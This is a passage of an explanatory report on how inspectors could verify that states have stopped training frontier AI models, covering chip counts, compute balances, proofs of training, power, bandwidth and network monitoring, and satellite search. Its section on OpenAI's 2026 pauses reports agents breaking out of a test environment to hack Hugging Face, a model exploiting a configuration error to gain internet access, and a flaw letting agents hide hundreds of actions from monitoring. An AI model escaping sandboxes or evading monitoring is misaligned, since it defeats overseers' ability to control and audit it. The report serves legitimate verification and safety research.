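Inspectors would then visit the data centres. MIRI, the research institute that published Scher and Thiergart's report, lists the inspectors' tasks in its *Summary* of the report: counting the chips, examining them for tampering, auditing the site's security and installing cameras. It considers this possible almost immediately with current technology. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) also rates periodic inspections and the tracking of shipments through manufacturers as highly ready. It gives a low rating to chips that report their own location, meaning that no working prototype exists.

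Inspectors could check a list of chips by examining a random sample. Suppose the list contains a million serial numbers and 5% of the chips are not at their listed locations. A random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. To detect a 1% shortfall with the same confidence, inspectors would need to check 299. The size of the fleet barely affects these numbers, but the method works only if inspectors choose at random and the state has no time to move chips to the chosen locations. Since anyone can copy a label, inspectors should also run a test calculation on some of the sampled chips and compare the results with those of a reference chip.

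A count shows what is in the building on the day of the visit, but not when the chips started running, which the balance also requires. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only 16 million were operating, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use. If a state claimed that a million chips had sat in crates for three months when they had been running, it would conceal about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

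### What outsiders can trace today

Public information is enough to draw up only a rough version of such a list. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Five American companies own 71% of the total, according to Epoch AI. The earlier figures from Koopmanschap and Barten showed that researchers can identify the owner of more than three-quarters of frontier chips, but can identify the building for only 15%.

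Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that its chip counts come from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. They are not based on serial numbers. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google, and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei, the other designers it covers.

Estimates of who uses the chips are even less precise. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The interval for Google DeepMind is 1.0 million to 2.5 million. The uncertainty about OpenAI alone is nearly half a million H100-equivalents in each direction, and that many chips could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, enough for several frontier runs. An inspectorate would therefore need access to the sellers' and buyers' own books. Barnett and colleagues argue that international tracking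 should start soon because delay will make it harder. Their argument is supported by Bogaart and colleagues' report that the computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months.

### The compute balance

With the list complete, the inspectorate can calculate how much computing the program could have done:

possible computing = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves while it is working. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so it is usually well below 100%. The inspectorate then subtracts everything the records explain:

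unexplained computing = possible computing − training − inference − idle time

Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests. The sum also includes idle time, measured as the computing that idle chips would have done if they had been working.

Take a state with a million H100s for a full year. The following is illustrative arithmetic, not data about any country. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a year has about 31.5 million seconds, and the example assumes a utilisation of 35%:

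1,000,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 31.5 × 10⁶ × 0.35 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The state's records might divide this total as follows.

| Entry | Share | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 45% | 4.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Experiments and small training runs | 30% | 3.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Declared large training runs | 10% | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Idle time and repairs | 10% | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Unexplained | 5% | 5.5 × 10²⁶ |

A 5% gap could hide the training of a frontier model, though it would be a good result in many other kinds of accounting. As of September 2025, the largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). The unexplained computing in the table is slightly more than that.

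A newer figure for a frontier training run is slightly higher. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It also puts the total at fifty million times the figure for GPT-1, which works out at about 9 × 10²⁶. The number is second-hand and may not count everything that went into the model, but it is adequate for a rough comparison. The gap in the table would cover about 60% of such a run, and a gap of 8% would cover all of it.

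Inspectors can learn more from where the missing hours fall than from their total. If a twentieth of every server's time is unexplained each week, the cause is probably poor measurement, but the same total concentrated in 200,000 chips at one site over three months looks like a training run. A state that cheated carefully would therefore spread the work thinly, which makes training slower and more awkward.

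Inspectors can also check the records of a declared run against what is physically possible. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas for Astra. If each sustained 1,060 trillion operations per second, a speed Nvidia has measured on one of its recent chips, 100,000 GPUs would need about 98 days to perform 9 × 10²⁶ operations. A log showing that such a run took two weeks would be false. If the log showed a year, inspectors would ask what else the chips had been doing.

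The model provides a second way to calculate the same total. For most language models, pre-training takes about six operations per active parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token, or fragment of text, in the data. A model with a trillion active parameters that trained on 150 trillion tokens would have needed 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹⁴, or 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the chip logs and the model's description give different totals, at least one of them is wrong. The method works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training material and the amount of computing depends on how it does so.

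### The least certain term

Inspectors can count chips exactly and read time off a calendar, so most of the error comes from utilisation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts it anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the engineers' skill. It can vary widely even when one company trains one model. Nvidia's engineers reached 1,258 trillion operations per second per chip when they trained a model on short sequences of text, but 30% less (883 trillion) when they trained the same model on very long ones, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026). When Meta trained Llama 3, the speed of the whole cluster rose and fell by 1–2% with the time of day.

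A wrong assumption can make an honest state look guilty or let a dishonest one hide training. Suppose the state's chips really ran at 35%, but the inspectorate assumes that competent engineers would have reached 45%. The inspectorate would calculate that the declared work needed only 78% of the hours, and an honest state would appear to be hiding what it did in the other 22%. Now suppose the inspectorate assumes 35% and the state secretly achieved 45%. The state could finish its declared work in 78% of the hours and use the rest for about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of hidden training, more than three runs the size of Astra's, without leaving a gap in the accounts.

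*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that inspectors assume high utilisation, so that a state cannot gain by being more efficient than expected, and that they help honest states reach that level. This could work for future monitoring, but nobody can make a closed program's past runs more efficient. The inspectorate would have to choose between assuming high utilisation, which could make an honest state appear to be hiding computing, and assuming a lower figure, which could let a dishonest state hide some.

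Another approach is to estimate operations from the chips' power consumption. However, training software often repeats a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result, and the repeat uses power without advancing the model. A state could exaggerate the amount of repetition to explain power it had used for something else.

Inference is no easier to convert into a number of chips. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes an index Epoch AI built to measure how many requests a chip can serve. By that index, the world's installed capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but measured by peak speed in 8-bit operations it grew only 2.6-fold. When Epoch tested the index on a real model, one of Nvidia's newest chips handled about half the predicted load. Inspectors who used such a formula to estimate how many chips a service had needed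 could be wrong by a factor of two.

The experiments line would probably cause the most disagreement. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the large companies test many training recipes before they commit to an expensive run. Thousands of short, abandoned jobs leave poor records. In the example above, overstating the experiments by a fifth would hide more computing than the 5% gap.

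A balance based on averages therefore cannot rule out one hidden frontier run in a fleet of a million chips. The inspectorate would do better to account for chip-hours, matching each one to a named job and then testing a sample of the jobs to see whether they take as long as claimed. This requires detailed logs, which a state may not have kept.

### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

The computing balance works like the uranium balance, but it counts chip-hours instead of the enrichment plant's operating days. In both, a modest error in one large term causes a large error in the result.

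Computing is easier to account for in one respect, because AI chips are discrete items from a handful of manufacturers and can be counted more easily than South Africa's depleted uranium could be measured.

When the uranium accounts did not balance, the depleted uranium still existed and could be measured again. Once a computation finishes, its heat dissipates and only the files its operators saved remain. If those files are missing, the gap in the accounts remains too. The trained model is a product of a kind, but a state can copy or hide it, and its size does not reveal how much computing was used to train it.

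Inspectors could also date the ink in South Africa's logbooks. Digital logs offer no such physical evidence of when entries were written, and an administrator can rewrite a year of entries in an afternoon without leaving a visible trace, unless an outsider holds a copy or cryptographic hash of the original.

An hour of inference and an hour of training also look the same on an invoice, so the balance depends on correctly recording what the hours were used for, as well as how many there were.

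Finally, physics fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb of a given design needs, but the amount of computing that matters keeps changing. Better algorithms let a state train the same model with less computing, so a tolerance that was safe one year may be too loose the next. The world's stock of chips is also growing. Between 2025 and 2026, its combined peak speed grew 2.6-fold, while the largest published training estimate grew about 1.8-fold, from Grok 4 to Astra. If both figures are right, one frontier run now takes up a smaller share of the world's computing than it did a year ago, so a balance has to be more accurate to find it.

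### Proofs of training

Cryptography can repair some of these weaknesses, provided the state uses it while the work is under way. The simplest tool is the digital fingerprint that inspectors in Baghdad took of computer drives, which cryptographers call a hash. If a state sends the inspectorate a fingerprint of its logs every night, the fingerprint reveals nothing about their contents, but the state cannot alter the logs later without causing a mismatch. The inspectorate can also establish the earliest date a result could have been produced by sending the state an unpredictable number to feed into the run. Any result that depends on that number must have come afterwards. Fingerprinting is ordinary technology that needs no further research.

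Inspectors can test whether a record was true when it was made by repeating part of the training. Jia and colleagues proposed this method in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. During training, the state saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's weights, along with the data and code it used between them. Inspectors pick random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, rerun the training from the earlier one and check whether the result is close to the later one. They cannot expect an exact match, because rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers. In some experiments, these differences were small compared with those produced by cheating.

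The sampling arithmetic is the same as for counting chips. If 5% of the segments between checkpoints are false, inspectors who rerun 59 segments will have a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment. For a run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP divided into 10,000 segments, rerunning 59 would take 1,000 H100s about six months. With 100,000 segments it would take 18 days, but the state would have to store ten times as many checkpoints, which are enormous files.

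A forger could also join the records of two unrelated runs, so that only one segment in thousands was false and a small sample would almost certainly miss it. Or he could work backwards from a finished model and invent a training history for it. Proof-of-training-data, which Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds tests designed to catch such forgeries. The starting weights must be verifiably random, which makes it difficult to begin from a model trained elsewhere. The data must be in a verifiably random order, because some forgeries depend on arranging them carefully. Inspectors also check every segment for sudden jumps in the weights and test whether each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training data, as real models do.

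*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls these defences powerful but notes that they have had only limited testing. The tests are rules of thumb, and no one has proved that they catch every forgery. The requirement for a random data order does not fit forms of reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own data during training, and frontier developers now depend on such methods. A state could also submit dishonest code, such as a "training" program that copies in finished weights hidden in the data, so inspectors would have to examine the code as well as run it.

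For a compute balance, padding may be the more serious threat. A state hiding a run must explain the chip-hours, so it might claim to have run the same job twice, or declare code full of calculations that it never performed. Inspectors can look for duplicates, but useless calculations in a large program are harder to find, and the same working paper calls this the hardest padding trick to counter.

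In a more ambitious scheme, chips would sign a certificate for each job they ran. Some AI chips already have security features that could support this, but a capable state could probably break the current versions, and certificates cannot cover jobs run before the chips began signing them. Barnett and colleagues give monitoring through chip hardware the same low readiness rating as location reporting.

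All these methods can show that a declared run took place, but they can rule out another run only by accounting for the chip-hours it would have used. The proofs and the balance therefore depend on each other, because the proofs justify the balance's entries for training and the balance puts an upper limit on the spare computing the state had for forging proofs.

### Records to keep from now on

Without records, outsiders have to guess how much computing was used to train a model. Epoch AI, for example, looked for models that had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by searching public leaderboards for scores as high as those of models known to have used that much. This method provides little information about models that were never released. A government that might one day have to prove it has closed its training program can make that far easier by keeping the following, even if it has no plans to stop.

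| Record | What inspectors could check with it |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers of all chips, with papers for delivery, installation, resale and scrapping | How many chips the program had, and when |
| Cloud contracts and invoices, including foreign ones | Rented computing |
| Job logs showing which chips ran which task, for whom and for how long | Whether the chip-hours add up |
| Power readings for each server | Whether chips declared idle were idle |
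| Code, data, random starting values and checkpoints for every large run | Whether the declared runs can be repeated |
| Totals for inference, with a random sample of requests and answers | The entry for inference |
| Some working servers of each type used | Reruns on the same hardware |
| Names of the engineers who ran the largest jobs | Explanations for anomalies |

A well-run data centre would want several of these records for its own purposes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing inference data would add around 0.01% to the cost of inference. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, since the requests may contain medical or classified information. The state could keep only a sample, which the inspectorate would choose from a list of fingerprints without seeing the contents. Nightly fingerprints of all the other records should go to several governments, so that they survive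 if one office loses its copy, as the IAEA lost its South African files.

The checkpoints are the best evidence of what the program trained, but they are also copies of the models. The state may have promised to destroy them, and keeping them would preserve what the program produced. But if the state deletes them before inspectors can check them, it loses its proof, as Iraq did when it destroyed its weapons. It would be sensible for the inspectorate to seal the checkpoints, rerun its samples on a cluster that both sides trust, and then watch the state erase them.

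A state that starts keeping these records in 2027 will still have no good account of 2025. For earlier years it can offer purchase documents, surviving logs and its engineers' memories, and the coalition would have to accept a wide margin of error. If the coalition is concerned about the frontier, that margin matters less over time, because a model trained secretly in 2025 falls further behind every year. The margin remains important if the coalition fears a particular ability that the old model already had, such as helping to design a biological weapon.

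## How could inspectors confirm that declared data centres no longer train frontier models?

Records of past computing show how a state used its chips before it gave up its program. The state could use any remaining chips to start another frontier run at any time, so inspectors also need to check what each declared data centre is doing now. A state can end frontier training at a site by switching the chips off, removing them, or converting the site to permitted work such as serving existing models to customers. Most states will prefer conversion because it lets them keep earning money from the chips, but it is the hardest of the three to check.

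### Switching the chips off

Chips cannot compute without power, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors confirm a shutdown by measuring the power a data centre draws, checking how much its backup generators could supply, and perhaps using thermal imaging. They estimate that this would take less than a year to set up, and it requires no access to the state's code or models.

A busy data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts. If its power meter still shows one megawatt after a shutdown, the cause could be lighting and pumps or 1,000 working chips, and inspectors would have to enter the building to find out. Other computers in the same building make the reading harder to interpret. They also make the shutdown more disruptive, because cutting the power stops them too.

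If a data centre has been powered down, a meter that inspectors can read remotely would reveal a restart within minutes. Without one, inspectors could seal the circuit breakers and check the seals at each visit. The seals would show that someone had restored the power, but would not prevent it. Staff could have the site running again within hours or days, so a shutdown proves only that no training run is currently under way. It makes most sense as a temporary step while inspectors count the chips and install their equipment.

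### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice said that it had stopped training its most advanced models. It first said so after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August it said that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), while the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

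In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. Public accounts give different dates for the pause. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) places the decision just after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports a later OpenAI statement that training had resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September. OpenAI gave the restart date on 23 October, so an outsider relying on the September announcement would have thought for three weeks after the restart that training was still paused.

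No public evidence shows that any outsider checked either pause. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the safeguards on OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year, but the review did not cover whether training had stopped. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

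OpenAI had not promised any government that it would stop, and nothing suggests that its statements were false. But the company was the only source for what each pause covered and when it ended. The review also gives inspectors a reason not to rely on a site's own activity logs, because AI agents running there may be able to avoid being logged.

### Removing the chips

If a state removes its chips, inspectors can record the serial numbers as the chips leave and match them on arrival, whether the chips will be destroyed or used by another country. Sealed containers would protect the chips in transit. Inspectors would then need only occasional visits to the data centre, along with power readings and satellite images that might show new deliveries.

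Removing a data centre's chips takes longer to undo than shutting it down, because the state has to get the chips back or buy others. Epoch AI assumes that three months pass between a chip's sale and its use, which gives a rough idea of the delay if somebody is willing to sell. But the building, its power connection and its cooling remain, so inspectors should keep watching a site after the last chip has gone.

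### Converting a site to permitted work

The chips at a converted site are still running, so inspectors have to establish what the chips are doing. How often inspectors need to check depends on how quickly a violation could happen there.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation would need about 300 days for a training run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size reported for GPT-6 Astra. Monthly checks would give inspectors several chances to catch it. But a coalition might set a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The same data centre could complete a run of that size in eight hours, so only continuous monitoring could reliably catch it.

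Researchers have proposed several kinds of monitoring, most of which nobody has yet used to check an AI agreement.

| Method | What it could detect | What it assumes | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors, cameras and seals | Chips or cables that someone adds, moves or swaps | Lasting access to the site | Yes, in other kinds of arms control |
| Limits on connections between chips | Many groups of chips joining one training run | Training needs far more communication than serving | The components mostly exist |
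| Power sensors | Work that looks electrically different from permitted work | An honest recording of the permitted work | Tested on single chips |
| Re-running samples | False descriptions of declared work | Full records and a computer that both sides trust | Tested in research only |
| Monitoring of network traffic | Data leaving the site that declared work does not explain | All traffic passes the monitoring point | As a design |
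| On-chip reporting | Prohibited programs running on a chip | The state cannot tamper with the chip | Some security features exist, but not a secure system |

The methods that rely on people and cameras are the most mature. Barnett and colleagues rate continuous monitoring of data centres as highly ready, chips that can only serve models as moderately ready, and monitoring through software as barely ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for immature technology. For example, if no sensor can reliably distinguish training from serving, an inspector can read the code the chips are running. This requires no new technology, but it exposes some of the state's most closely guarded secrets, and inspectors must be sure that the code shown to them is what the chips are running.

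The draft treaty gives inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips at first, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant mechanisms to build into them. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that inspectors live on site with limited communication with their home countries, so that they can see sensitive work but can't easily pass it on.

### Limiting the connections

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on connections between chips especially promising because inspectors can check them without seeing any code. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange corrections to its weights. A small group of chips can serve the finished model, and it only has to receive requests and send back answers. Inspectors could therefore let the chips communicate quickly within each small group, or pod, but only very slowly with anything outside it.

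One worked example uses pods of 128 H100s and Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights. In ordinary training, a pod would have to send a two-byte correction for every weight, about 810 gigabytes in total, every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. A pod serving the model would need only about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

A state trying to cheat would use training methods that need less communication. Scher and Thiergart estimate that known techniques might together reduce the bandwidth needed 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second (1 megabit per second), which is enough to serve text but would still slow training that uses these techniques about 100-fold.

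A pod of 128 H100s can still train a model by itself. At 35% utilisation, it would take about 640 years to complete a run the size of Astra's but less than nine months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Connection limits therefore work well against frontier runs but poorly against a ban set at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Bandwidth limits on pods also have practical problems. Loading the Llama model into a pod at the permitted speed would take about 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. The fast connection should carry data inwards only, because pods could otherwise use it to exchange training updates. Inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and radio links, and the limit might rule out services that produce images or video. The state could also undo the arrangement quickly by flipping the switches or replacing the cables, which cameras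 would show but could not prevent. Chips that were physically unsuited to training would make conversion harder to reverse, but engineers could probably adapt some of today's serving chips for training.

### Reading the electric current

Inspectors could also record the electrical pattern of permitted work and raise an alarm when a chip departs from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one Nvidia H200 chip running a small model. He clamped a sensor around a supply cable and fitted a detection program to recordings of the chip idling and serving the model. Although these recordings included no training, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which the chip switched from serving to training and back,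 typically taking no more than three seconds to do so.

Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training and were worse at detecting training disguised in some ways they had not seen before. Kimpson reports that detection fell as low as 43% in one study of these detectors. His method avoids this problem because a cheat has to make training closely resemble the permitted work, rather than just look different from usual training.

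However, the method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. Some recordings are used to model what that work looks like, and others to set how unusual a reading must be to trigger an alarm. When Kimpson added just 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the program stopped detecting one form of disguised training altogether. The inspector had no warning of this, because permitted work still raised no alarm. A test with undisguised training would not have exposed the fault either, since the program still caught more than 99% of it. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the code while they made the recordings, and make new ones whenever the state changed its service.

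False alarms would be a problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but inspectors could not investigate each chip separately. They could instead look for simultaneous alarms on thousands of chips, since a frontier run needs that many. Kimpson did not test the monitor on a large cluster or against an operator who adjusted how he disguised training to fool it.

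### Checking the declared work

A sensor that detects serving does not show which model the chips are serving. To check, inspectors could choose some past requests at random, rerun them on the declared model and compare the answers with the recorded ones, much as they would rerun training segments. This can expose false entries in the records, but not work the state never recorded.

Monitoring the site's network traffic could help to fill that gap. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would fingerprint all the data passing through and send only the fingerprints to the inspectors, while the state kept the data. Inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random and ask the state to supply the matching data to a secure facility,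 which would check that the declared work had produced it. As with chip counts, a random sample is enough, since 3,200 checks would probably expose a state that had misreported only 0.1% of its records.

The device would not stop a state from secretly training a model inside the building, but it would make it hard to send the model out. It would also rewrite the technical labels on each packet of data and change the packet's timing, because a state could hide messages in either. Guards and cameras would still be needed to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a drive. Nobody has built the device, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

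Inspectors could learn the most from chips that reported their own activity, but both sides would have to trust the chips. A state might tamper with those on its territory, and it might suspect that a foreign manufacturer had added a way to spy on it.

### Six layers

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines many of these methods in a framework of six layers. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters combined with re-running samples. The other three layers rely on people and consist of protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper concludes that any one layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so using several would provide a safeguard if one failed.

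The layers are described as largely independent, which matters because checks that miss the same things add little to one another. But some technical layers share a weakness. Network devices and power sensors both produce data that inspectors would need to analyse confidentially, probably on computers that both sides trust. If the state corrupted those computers, it could defeat both layers. The technical layers also cover only the chips that inspectors have found, whereas a whistleblower might report a site that inspectors did not know about.

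The paper predicts that a capable state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. It suggests that the methods that rely on people could be ready sooner, but their effectiveness would depend on how many staff knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

### When serving is part of training

Most of these methods depend on training and serving being different kinds of work. Reinforcement learning makes them harder to tell apart because each attempt the model makes at a task is inference, the same operation as answering a customer. The computer that scores the attempts and adjusts the weights can be somewhere else.

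When a model learns from its own attempts at a task, generating those attempts can take most of the computing. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter to produce a token of text and six to learn from it. If developers kept only one attempt in ten for learning, generation would take 20 operations for every six used in learning, or 77% of the total. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the result will be similar for any process that produces many attempts and keeps only a few.

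A site could do most of the work of a frontier training run by generating text, and the state could still truthfully declare it "inference only". Its power use would probably look like that of ordinary serving. Re-running a sample would confirm that the declared model had produced the text. Connection limits would let the text out because it needs no more bandwidth than answers to customers. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the limits they propose may lose much of their value if training comes to consist mainly of generating text.

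Inspectors could make hidden training harder by allowing the site to serve only a fixed list of models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model that makes the attempts has to be updated as it learns, so its answers would soon stop matching the listed version. But a state could also use a listed model, unchanged, to write training material for a different model. Inspectors would not detect this by comparing answers, because the listed model's answers would always match.

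To detect whether text generated at a data centre is being used to train a frontier model, inspectors would need to know who requested the text and what happened to it. Thousands of attempts at the same mathematics problem, all for one government agency, would be suspicious, although an honest research service might produce a similar pattern. Inspectors are more likely to learn what the text is for from engineers than from sensors, so interviews and whistleblowers become more important as reinforcement learning grows.

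A coalition should therefore ask for more than a promise that the site will only run inference. It could let the site serve listed models to identified customers, but forbid anyone from using the outputs to train a frontier model. It should also count the compute used to generate text towards the size of any training run that uses that text. Recipients could still train on the text at an undeclared site. For a related reason, Scher expects checks on how chips are used to give high confidence only if they cover virtually all relevant clusters.

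### Checking without learning secrets

The more closely inspectors examine a site's work, the more they may learn about its models, customers and military uses. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Under the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to let the agency check material from dismantled nuclear weapons without learning the weapons' design.

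Their solution was an information barrier, which uses shielding, electronics and software to take a secret measurement and show the inspector only whether the object passed. For a container of plutonium, the instrument would check whether plutonium was present, whether its mix of isotopes was suitable for weapons, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. The inspector would see only a green or red light for each question. The three parties developed the method and worked on the legal terms, but neither country placed weapons material under the system.

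They also left a problem of trust unresolved. The host country must be sure that the instrument does not leak secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that a green light is genuine, so each side has reason to suspect an instrument built by the other. Inspectors cannot freely take it apart after use, because it may still contain secret data. The host could supply several identical instruments and let inspectors choose one to use and another to dismantle, but this works only if the instruments really are identical and nobody tampers with the one chosen for use afterwards.

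A green light also proves only that the item passed the device's tests. Plutonium could pass all three without having come from a warhead. Similarly, a device at a data centre that showed only "no training" would not reveal whether the chips were generating text for a training run elsewhere.

The network device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues avoids part of the trust problem, because neither side would have to trust a processor built by the other. Its fingerprints would travel to the inspectors as light through an optical fibre, and a simple splitter would send the state an identical copy. The state could then confirm that only the expected fingerprints were leaving, but could not alter what the inspectors received.

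But the facility that later examined the underlying data would still need computers that both sides trusted. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of methods for detecting malicious circuits hidden in chips, which found that no single method was sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Their design reduces the number of machines that both sides must trust, but the Trilateral Initiative's problem remains at that facility. Re-running also doesn't reproduce the original answers exactly, and a state could hide information in the small differences.

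A state might refuse to let even a trusted facility handle data from a military data centre. It could offer connection limits instead, since inspectors can check switches and cables without learning what the chips are computing. The coalition could then be fairly confident that the site was not hosting a large conventional training run, but it could not tell whether the site was generating text for a training run elsewhere.

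## How could inspectors look for hidden training and continuing research?

Checks at declared data centres cannot rule out that training has moved elsewhere. Inspectors also have to search for undeclared sites that may not exist, and for researchers who may be continuing with very little equipment. A site large enough for a frontier training run is difficult to hide, but nobody knows how to find every cluster big enough for algorithm research.

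### Cooling, heat and electricity

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs conspicuous machinery to get rid of it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the features that distinguish an AI data centre in satellite images. Analysts can also use older images to see when builders cleared the land and put the roof on, so emptying the building later does not remove the evidence. Epoch AI's public catalogue, *AI Data Centers*, covered 75 sites by 4 August 2026.

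Inspectors can also use satellite images to check what a state or company declares. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis with company announcements, and found inconsistencies.

Satellites become less useful as sites get smaller, because the cooling equipment starts to look ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with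 common air-conditioning units.

The evidence cited for satellites being able to detect data centres above 10 megawatts comes from one test of recognition software by Joshua Clymer. The software identified every known data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Nobody was trying to hide these sites, so the test provides little evidence about whether the software would find data centres that a government was hiding.

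The table below shows, for each size of site, what an outsider might notice and how much the site could compute. As before, the calculations use 35% utilisation and a frontier run the size of Astra's. The chip costs are based on Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| H100s at the site | Cost of the chips | Most visible feature | Time for a frontier run | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
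|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | Very large cooling plant and power supply | 300 days | 8 hours |
| 10,000 | $310 million | Cooling towers beside a small building | 8 years | 3 days |
| 1,000 | $31 million | Chillers like those on a hospital | 80 years | 33 days |
| 100 | $3.1 million | None | 800 years | 11 months |

The less computation the coalition allows for training, the smaller the sites inspectors must be able to find. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A single overlooked site with 1,000 chips could break the lowest limit in about a month, but would hardly matter under the highest.

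Infrared images could show that a supposedly empty building is giving off heat. SatVu, a British company, says its images have a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night, and that a future group of satellites could provide up to 20 visits a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. These are company claims, and nobody has published a detection rate for hidden AI sites. The images also can't show whether the heat comes from computers, or what those computers are working on.

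Electricity records have a similar limitation. A utility would notice a data centre's nearly constant power use, because most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and the US government has identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Inspectors can still use unusual loads to choose which sites to visit. Estimates cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. Smaller data centres would be harder to pick out, because there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts and millions of other customers use about that much power.

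*Verification methods for international AI agreements* distinguishes methods that need little or no access from those that need the suspected state's approval. Governments can use satellites without asking, but they usually need a utility's cooperation to read its power records, and the suspected state may own the utility. Those records would also miss a site with its own generators, so Scher and Thiergart want the search to include off-grid power. They note that 100,000 H100s need roughly 130 megawatts, and some aircraft carriers' reactors can generate more than that.

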